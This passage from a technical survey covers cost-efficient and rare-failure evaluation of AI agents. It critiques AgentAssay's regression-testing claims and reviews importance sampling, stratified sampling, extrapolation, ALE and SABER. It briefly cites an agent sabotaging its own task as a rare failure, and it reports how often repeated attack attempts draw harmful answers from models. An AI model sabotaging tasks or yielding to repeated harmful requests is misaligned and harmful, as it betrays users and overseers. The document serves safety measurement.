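where $a_e$ and $a_c$ are the weights. The denominator gives $Z$ the right spread for any weights if the z-scores are independent, which fixes the problem with the limit. The documentation of SciPy, a widely used Python library for scientific computing, warns that such methods assume independent p-values from tests based on continuous distributions. Pass/fail counts from 5 runs are far from continuous. If the two z-scores had a correlation of 0.8 and equal weights, a nominal one-sided 5% test would raise false alarms about 11% of the time.

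Stouffer's method also keeps the more basic weakness of combined p-values, that the proxy alone can trigger the alarm.

### Screening with the proxy

The project's user guide, *Token Efficient Testing* (Bhardwaj, 2026), describes yet another procedure under the same name. The developer first runs every scenario on the cheap model, then reruns only those without a clear pass or fail on the expensive model. *AgentAssay*'s package page likewise describes using cheap models for initial screening and expensive models for confirmation.

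Bhardwaj estimates that if the cheap model settles 60–70% of the scenarios, the developer pays full price for only the remaining 30–40%. But the target model never attempts the settled scenarios, so their verdicts are based only on the cheap model's behaviour. Suppose an update breaks the target model's behaviour on 10 scenarios but doesn't affect the cheap model. If the cheap model clearly passes 7 of those 10, the developer will miss those 7 regressions.

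This method uses the low-fidelity evaluation as a replacement for the high-fidelity one, so it has the bias that multi-fidelity estimation was designed to remove. A developer could estimate the bias by also running the target model on a random sample of the settled scenarios. The guide advises against screening when "model-specific behavior" is the subject of the test. That exception covers many of the changes developers would want to check, since models often respond differently to the same edit.

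Screening can still help find problems early. If a new prompt makes the cheap model fail every scenario, the developer has good reason to check the prompt before paying for expensive runs.

### What the experiments measured

The experiments covered 7,605 runs of five models and cost \$227. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Mistral-Large-3, Llama-4-Maverick and Phi-4. The three scenarios were online shopping, customer support and writing code. The first 5,250 runs measured how much the models' behaviour varied. Average output ranged from 106 tokens per run for Llama-4-Maverick to 561 for Mistral-Large-3, and average response time from 0.6 to 12.9 seconds.

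The tasks were very short. The most expensive model cost about a third of a cent per run, compared with \$5 to \$15 for the complex agents that the proposal is meant to help test. The results may not carry over to those agents, because longer runs leave more room for random variation.

The main experiment compared five ways of checking for a regression, using four of the models.

| Method | Average new runs | Average cost | Reported power |
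|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 100 | \$0.287 | 0 |
| Sequential test | 22 | \$0.064 | 0 |
| Sequential test with fingerprints | 20.3 | \$0.059 | 0.86 |
| The same with adaptive budget | 20.3 | \$0.058 | 0.86 |
| Full system | 0 | \$0 | 0.94 |

None of the five tests the multi-fidelity step on its own. The full system nominally includes it, but made no new runs on either the target or a proxy. The results don't include a correlation between two models' fingerprints, so the 0.82 in the worked example isn't based on a measurement. The experiment therefore provides no evidence for the claimed savings of 2.4 and 3.7 times.

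It doesn't test the detection of performance regressions either. The pass rate stayed at 100% for every model and scenario, and nobody deliberately made an agent worse. The paper says that experiments with induced regressions are in preparation.

The 78% saving from sequential testing follows almost entirely from the settings. Every run passed, so the test always stopped after 22 runs. Wald's test accepts a pass rate of 100% over one of 90% after that many consecutive passes with the stated α and β, since $0.9^{22}$ is 0.098, just below the stopping limit of 0.105. The saving comes from comparing those 22 runs with the 100 chosen for the fixed test. A fixed test of 22 runs that raised an alarm after any failure would have had the same 10% chance of missing a drop to 90%, so stopping early saves nothing compared with that test when agents never fail.

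The reported power is harder to interpret, because the paper doesn't say what effect the tests were supposed to detect or how large it was. The two pass-rate tests correctly have zero power here, because there was no drop in pass rate to detect. The fingerprint test reported a difference in 0.86 of comparisons. If those comparisons were between runs of the same unchanged agent, 0.86 would be a false-alarm rate, 17 times the nominal 5%. If the agents did differ, the difference left every run passing. Running the test on two samples from one unchanged agent would show which explanation is right.

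The full system's 100% saving conflicts with the paper's own analysis. Stored runs can replace new ones for some checks, such as which tools an agent has used. But the paper acknowledges that a regression test needs runs of the new version, which don't exist until someone pays for them. For such a test, stored runs can supply only the baseline, which halves the number of new runs if both versions need the same number.

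The reported number of runs is also inconsistent. The main experiment included 250 comparisons with each method, so the fixed test alone would have used 25,000 runs, more than three times the reported total. Either the comparisons reused the same runs, and so weren't independent, or the total counts each comparison as a single run. The first version of *AgentAssay*, from 3 March 2026, reported 6,500 runs, which equals the 5,250 early runs plus 1,250 comparisons. That version also reported a cost of \$59.64 and a power of 79%. The later version still gives the power as 79% in some places and as the newer 86% in others, probably because the revision was incomplete.

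Development of the software continued after the paper, and PyPI (2026), the public index of Python packages, lists version 0.2.3, dated 17 April. A brief search in December 2026 found no replication, no published reply and no results from the promised experiments with induced regressions. *AgentAssay and the Regression Testing Gap* repeats the 86% figure and notes that the paper has a single author, but reports no new test. Its sample code raises an alarm whenever one new run's fingerprint is more than 0.15 from the baseline, and the false-alarm rate of this rule is unknown.

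A direct test of the idea would be cheap at the experiment's prices. A researcher could weaken an agent's instructions until its pass rate fell from 80% to 70%, then check how often each method detected the drop. A conventional comparison with 90% power needs about 634 runs, allowing for the larger variance of scores at 70%, and would cost about \$2.10 even with the most expensive of these models. Repeating the comparison with a proxy at the same total cost would measure the real saving, and repeating the tests with an unchanged agent would measure the false-alarm rate.

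## Behaviours too rare for averaging

Many safety questions concern behaviour that occurs in 1% of runs or fewer, such as an agent sabotaging its own task. Rates this low are expensive to estimate, because the error has to be small relative to the rate itself. With $n$ runs and a true failure rate $p$, the relative standard error is

$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

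Since $np$ is the expected number of failures, a relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures. Getting that many takes about 10,000 runs at a failure rate of 1%, and ten million at a rate of 1 in 100,000. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) puts the number of samples needed to estimate an event that rare at about a million, which would contain only about ten failures and leave a relative error of about 32%.

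A sample without failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. After 300 runs without a failure, for example, the true rate could still be 1%. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) compared 50 versions of a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing. During ordinary random testing, 36 never fell, so the test couldn't rank those 36 against each other.

### Why a control variate gains little

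The two-level estimator can remove at most a share $\rho^2$ of the variance. As with smaller models, a difference between the two pass/fail rates limits this share. If the expensive system fails at a rate $p$ and the proxy at a higher rate $q$, the limit is

$$\rho_{max}^2 = \frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}$$

If the expensive system fails 2% of the time and the proxy 10%, the correlation between their scores is at most 0.43, so even a free proxy cuts the variance of the estimate by at most 18%. With failure rates of 0.1% and 5%, the reduction is at most 2%, because most of the variation in the proxy's scores comes from false alarms, which don't help to predict the expensive system's failures.

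The evaluator could make a cheap grader stricter about what it flags, until it also flags 2% of the runs. But it would then usually miss more failures, which lowers the correlation too. If it flags 2% and catches 60% of the failures, the correlation is 0.59 and the largest possible reduction is 35%.

### Letting the cheap score choose the runs

A proxy with many false alarms can still help find failures. If 2% of items are failures and the proxy flags 10% of items, including every failure, then a flagged item has a 20% chance of being a failure. *Multi-fidelity importance sampling* uses the proxy's scores to choose which items to run on the high-fidelity system, then corrects the estimate for that choice. Chaudhuri and Willcox recommend it when a small region of the inputs dominates the estimate, and recommend control variates when the proxy is informative across all inputs.

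The evaluator runs the proxy on all $N$ items and gives each item a selection probability, which is higher where the proxy suggests a failure. The expensive system then attempts $n$ items drawn with those probabilities. The estimate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{y_i}{N q_i}$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the expensive system fails on the $i$-th item drawn, and $q_i$ is that item's probability of selection on each draw.

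Dividing by $q_i$ keeps the estimate unbiased, as it does when an evaluator decides run by run whether to get a trusted score. This works only if $q_i$ is above zero for every item on which the system could fail. Nobody knows in advance which items those are, so every item must have some chance of being selected. The proxy's mistakes then make the estimate noisier but don't bias it.

Engineers developed the method for simulations with continuous inputs. *Entropy-based adaptive design for contour finding and estimating reliability* (2021) describes the original version, in which the analyst runs the low-fidelity model on many inputs and fits a mixture of bell curves to those that lead to failure. The analyst then runs the high-fidelity model on inputs drawn from that mixture. Bell curves never reach zero, so every input has some chance of being drawn.

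Uesato and colleagues prove that if the system's outputs are random, the best probability of selecting an item is proportional to the square root of its chance of failure. An item 100 times as likely to fail as another should be selected ten times as often. They estimated these chances from versions of the same agent from earlier in training, which failed more often. The table shows how many runs they needed for the estimated failure rate to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time.

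| Simulated task | Random testing | Importance sampling | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving without hitting a wall | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Humanoid that must not fall | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

These savings depend on the weaker versions failing in similar situations to the final agent. If the final agent has a new kind of failure, the predictor may give those situations very low probabilities, and a small sample will then usually underestimate the failure rate.

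Pinterest also uses the method in daily production to estimate the share of views that go to posts that break its rules (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). A post's chance of selection is proportional to its number of views times the sum of a risk score and a small constant. The constant lets posts with very low scores still be selected. If the risk model gets worse over time, the confidence intervals widen, but the estimate doesn't drift with it.

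### One pool, both ways

In a hypothetical pool of 10,000 prompts, 100 trigger the failure. A low-fidelity model flags 500 prompts, including 80 of those 100. The other 20 are among the 9,500 unflagged prompts.

For the control variate, both models fail together on 0.8% of the prompts, so the correlation is

$$\rho = \frac{0.008 - 0.01 \times 0.05}{\sqrt{0.0099 \times 0.0475}} \approx 0.35$$

Its square is 0.12, so the control variate cuts the variance by about 12%.

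The alternative is a stratified version of importance sampling, which fixes the number of expensive runs in each group. If $W_h$ is group $h$'s share of the pool, $\bar y_h$ the failure rate among its $n_h$ expensive runs, and $S_h$ the standard deviation of a single result, then

$$\hat p = \sum_h W_h\,\bar y_h, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat p) = \sum_h \frac{W_h^2 S_h^2}{n_h}$$

The variance is smallest when $n_h$ is proportional to $W_hS_h$, a rule called *Neyman allocation*. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) traces it to a 1934 paper. Flagged prompts fail 16% of the time, so $S_h$ is 0.367 and $W_hS_h$ is 0.0183. Unflagged prompts fail 0.21% of the time, so $S_h$ is 0.0458 and $W_hS_h$ is 0.0435. About 30% of the expensive runs should therefore go to the flagged prompts, although they make up only 5% of the pool.

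| Method, with 500 expensive runs | Standard error | Variance reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.44 points | – |
| Control variate | 0.42 points | 12% |
| Stratified, 25 flagged and 475 unflagged | 0.42 points | 12% |
| Stratified, 150 flagged and 350 unflagged | 0.28 points | 61% |

These figures exclude a small further gain from never running the same prompt twice. Stratification with runs allocated in proportion to group size does exactly as well as the control variate, so the improvement from 12% to 61% comes entirely from moving runs to the flagged group. Drawing prompts at random with the best selection probabilities, instead of fixing the number of runs in each group, gives a reduction of 60%.

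Adding a control variate to the stratified estimate wouldn't help, because all the prompts in a group have the same low-fidelity score. Combining the two methods can help when scores are continuous. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) adds the low-fidelity model's estimated failure rate to a weighted estimate of that model's error, and the sum remains unbiased.

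The gain depends heavily on how many failures the cheap model catches. The next table keeps the flag rate at 5%.

| Failures among flagged prompts | Control variate | Best stratified design | Runs on flagged prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 29% | 18% |
| 80% | 12% | 61% | 30% |
| 95% | 17% | 83% | 47% |

### One missed failure

The unflagged prompts contain a fifth of the failures but cause 71% of the remaining variance. Each of the 350 unflagged runs represents about 27 prompts, so one failure among them adds 0.27 percentage points to the estimate. The expected number of failures in the 150 flagged runs is 24.

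| Failures in 350 unflagged runs | Probability | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 0.80% |
| 1 | 35% | 1.07% |
| 2 | 13% | 1.34% |

The estimates average 1% over many repetitions, but nearly half of the time the evaluator finds no failures among the unflagged prompts and gets an estimate of 0.80%. The usual standard error is then too small, because it treats the failure rate in that group as known to be zero, and the resulting interval is 0.5–1.1%. But 350 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.85% among unflagged prompts, which would double the estimate to 1.6%. A threshold test should use a separate upper limit for the failure rate among unflagged prompts.

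Concentrating too many runs on the flagged prompts makes this worse. With 80% of the runs on flagged prompts, the stratified design is no better than a random sample. With 90%, the variance nearly doubles, and one unflagged failure adds 1.9 points to the estimate. If the evaluator skips the unflagged prompts, the estimate settles at 0.8% however many runs they use.

A small pilot can cause the same mistake. Fifty unflagged pilot runs would contain no failure 90% of the time, and Neyman allocation would then assign that group no further runs. When Morikawa and colleagues tested allocation rules on online comments, rules that relied on such pilot estimates could do more than ten times worse than the best allocation. Their own method stayed within about 8% of the best allocation. It draws a plausible variance for each group, so a group with few runs can still get more.

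*A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) recommends allocating runs in proportion to group size by default, and using Neyman allocation only when the cheap predictions are well calibrated. For rare failures, that default gives up most of the gain. A compromise is to shift runs towards flagged prompts, but by less than Neyman allocation would. Even with 10% of the runs on flagged prompts, the variance in the example falls by 45%. In Liu and colleagues' study of human evaluation, making the automatic grader's probabilities less extreme before allocating labels lowered the error in 20 of 27 cases, while making them more extreme raised it in 26.

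Mistakes by the trusted grader matter more as failures become rarer. Dobi and colleagues point out that if 0.1% of posts violate a rule and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the apparent violations are false. Unequal weights can magnify such mistakes. In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) used a small model to choose test questions for a larger one and typically reduced the error by 25–50%. The method did badly on one dataset, which had many incorrect labels. In the example, someone should check every failure found among the unflagged prompts, which would usually mean one or two transcripts.

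### Sampling answers from an altered model

Choosing prompts carefully doesn't help when a model fails only once in thousands of attempts at the same prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next token. It gave at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling.

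Their method applies importance sampling to the answers. It draws them from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then multiplies each failure by

$$\frac{\text{probability of this answer under the original model}}{\text{probability of this answer under the altered model}}$$

This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling. Five hundred samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas the same number of direct samples would produce an average of 0.05 failures. The method needs access to the model's weights, and the experiments didn't cover reasoning models or longer conversations.

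The altered model must be able to produce every failing answer that the original can. Angell and colleagues ensure this by mixing some of the original model's token probabilities into the altered model's. If the original's share is one half, no token can have a weight above 2. But the weights multiply across tokens, so a 100-token answer could in principle have a weight of $2^{100}$. Answers with huge weights almost never appear in a sample, so the method can underestimate the failure rate in most samples even though it is unbiased.

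Very low estimates are also hard to check. For one request, the method estimated that the model Phi-4 had a failure probability of 5 in a trillion, which is far too low to confirm with 10,000 direct samples. One of 25 ordinary rewordings of that request had an estimated probability of 0.15%. A precise estimate for one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how often users will see the failure.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* generates answers with the original model instead of the altered one, and devotes more of the budget to continuing partial answers that look informative about the rare event. In weighted ensemble methods generally, when a partial answer is split into two copies, each copy gets half its weight, which keeps the estimate unbiased.

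### Extrapolating from models that fail more often

*Logit path extrapolation*, also from 2026, blends the next-token probabilities of the model under test with those of a less safe variant, instead of reweighting individual answers. It measures the failure rate at several blends where failures are common, then fits a straight line to the logarithm of the rate and extends it to the original model. If the rate is 10% three steps away from the original and 1% two steps away, the line predicts 0.01% for the original.

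Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tried a line of this kind on Qwen3-8B and a version of it fine-tuned to compare secret tokens securely. An ordinary comparison counted as a failure because its running time can leak the secret. Two thousand runs of either model typically contained no failures. Estimates from a line through four blends, with 4,096 runs in total, were within a factor of about 2.5 of the directly measured rate for each model, which the researchers attribute partly to luck. The direct measurements took about 87 times as many runs.

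Their own method, ALE, needs labelled runs at only one blend. It chooses the blend without labels, from how far the blend's answers have moved from the base model's. It then gets the slope of the line from the failures themselves. If $P(t)$ is the failure rate at blend $t$ and $p_t(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$, then

$$\frac{d\log P(t)}{dt} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{d\log p_t(y)}{dt}\ \middle|\ y \text{ is a failure}\right]$$

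The token probabilities show how quickly each failing answer becomes more or less likely as the blend changes, and the average over all the failures is the slope. In the token example, 124 of 1,024 runs at one blend failed, which was enough to estimate both the rate and the slope. In 37 of 41 tests, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. With up to about 1,000 labelled runs, the method estimated rates as low as about 1 in 100,000.

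An estimate that may be off by a factor of three is accurate enough to distinguish a rate of 1 in 100,000 from 1 in 1,000, but not from 1 in 50,000. The effect of a small error in the slope also grows with the distance extrapolated. The fine-tuned model was 5.5 steps from the measured blend, so an error of 0.2 per step in the natural logarithm would multiply the estimate by $e^{1.1}$, or about 3.

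Both methods assume that the line stays straight where nobody has measured it. If it bends, more runs at the same blends reduce the noise in the estimate but not the error caused by the bend. The line can bend when a model fails in more than one way. Suppose the original model has one kind of failure at a rate of 1 in 100,000 and another at 4 in 100,000, and only the first becomes common in the blends. The line then predicts about 1 in 100,000, a fifth of the true rate. Importance sampling with the same blend would usually miss the second kind too, but its estimate would still be right on average.

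ALE calculates an importance-sampling estimate from the same runs. Reichherzer and colleagues found this estimate more accurate than extrapolation for short expressions that fail in only one way. For longer functions with several kinds of failure, extrapolation avoided the largest errors of importance sampling. A large gap between the two estimates is a reason to do more direct runs.

### Extrapolating from a small number of attempts

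Another approach uses only the model under test and predicts what would happen with more attempts. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) estimates the share of harmful requests on which an attacker succeeds at least once in $N$ attempts. Their method, SABER, assumes that each request has a fixed chance of success per attempt and that these chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1.

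The simple alternative uses each request's observed success rate, which underestimates the risk. A request with a 0.2% chance of success per attempt has an 82% chance of showing no success in 100 attempts. The simple alternative then predicts that the request will never succeed, although the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 86%.

Under the Beta assumption, the share of requests without a success shrinks roughly as a power of the number of attempts. If $A_n$ is the share with at least one success in $n$ attempts, the prediction for $N$ attempts is

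$$\hat A_N = 1 - (1-A_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a}$$

where $a$ is a parameter of the fitted Beta distribution. For example, if 60% of requests succeed within 100 attempts and $a$ is 0.3, the formula predicts 80% within 1,000.

The test covered 159 requests and 12 combinations of attack, model and grader. SABER used 100 attempts per request to predict the share of requests on which an attack would succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. Its average error was 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the simple method. But the true shares were all above 72%, so the test didn't include models that resist most requests even after 1,000 attempts.

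The Beta distribution also implies that every request eventually succeeds if it is tried enough times. In the example above, the formula predicts that 90% of requests succeed at least once within 10,000 attempts each, and 97% within a million. If the model would never comply with 15% of the requests, the true share could not exceed 85%. Making 100 attempts per request can't reliably distinguish a zero chance of success from a very small one. A curve fitted to one set of requests may also not apply to another.

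| Method | Source of the runs | Assumption behind the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified sampling by proxy | original model, selected prompts | every prompt has a known chance of selection |
| Importance sampling of answers | altered model | the altered model can produce every failing answer |
| Logit path extrapolation | several blends | the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line |
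| ALE's extrapolation | one blend | the slope at that blend holds all the way to the original model |
| SABER | original model, few attempts per request | chances of success follow a Beta distribution |

The evaluator controls the selection probabilities in stratified sampling, but has to test the assumptions behind an extrapolation. They can do this by predicting a rate just high enough to measure. With 100 attempts per request, for instance, they could fit SABER to the first 20 and compare its prediction with the measured result for all 100. A bad prediction would rule the method out for that model, while a good one would support it only over that fivefold range.
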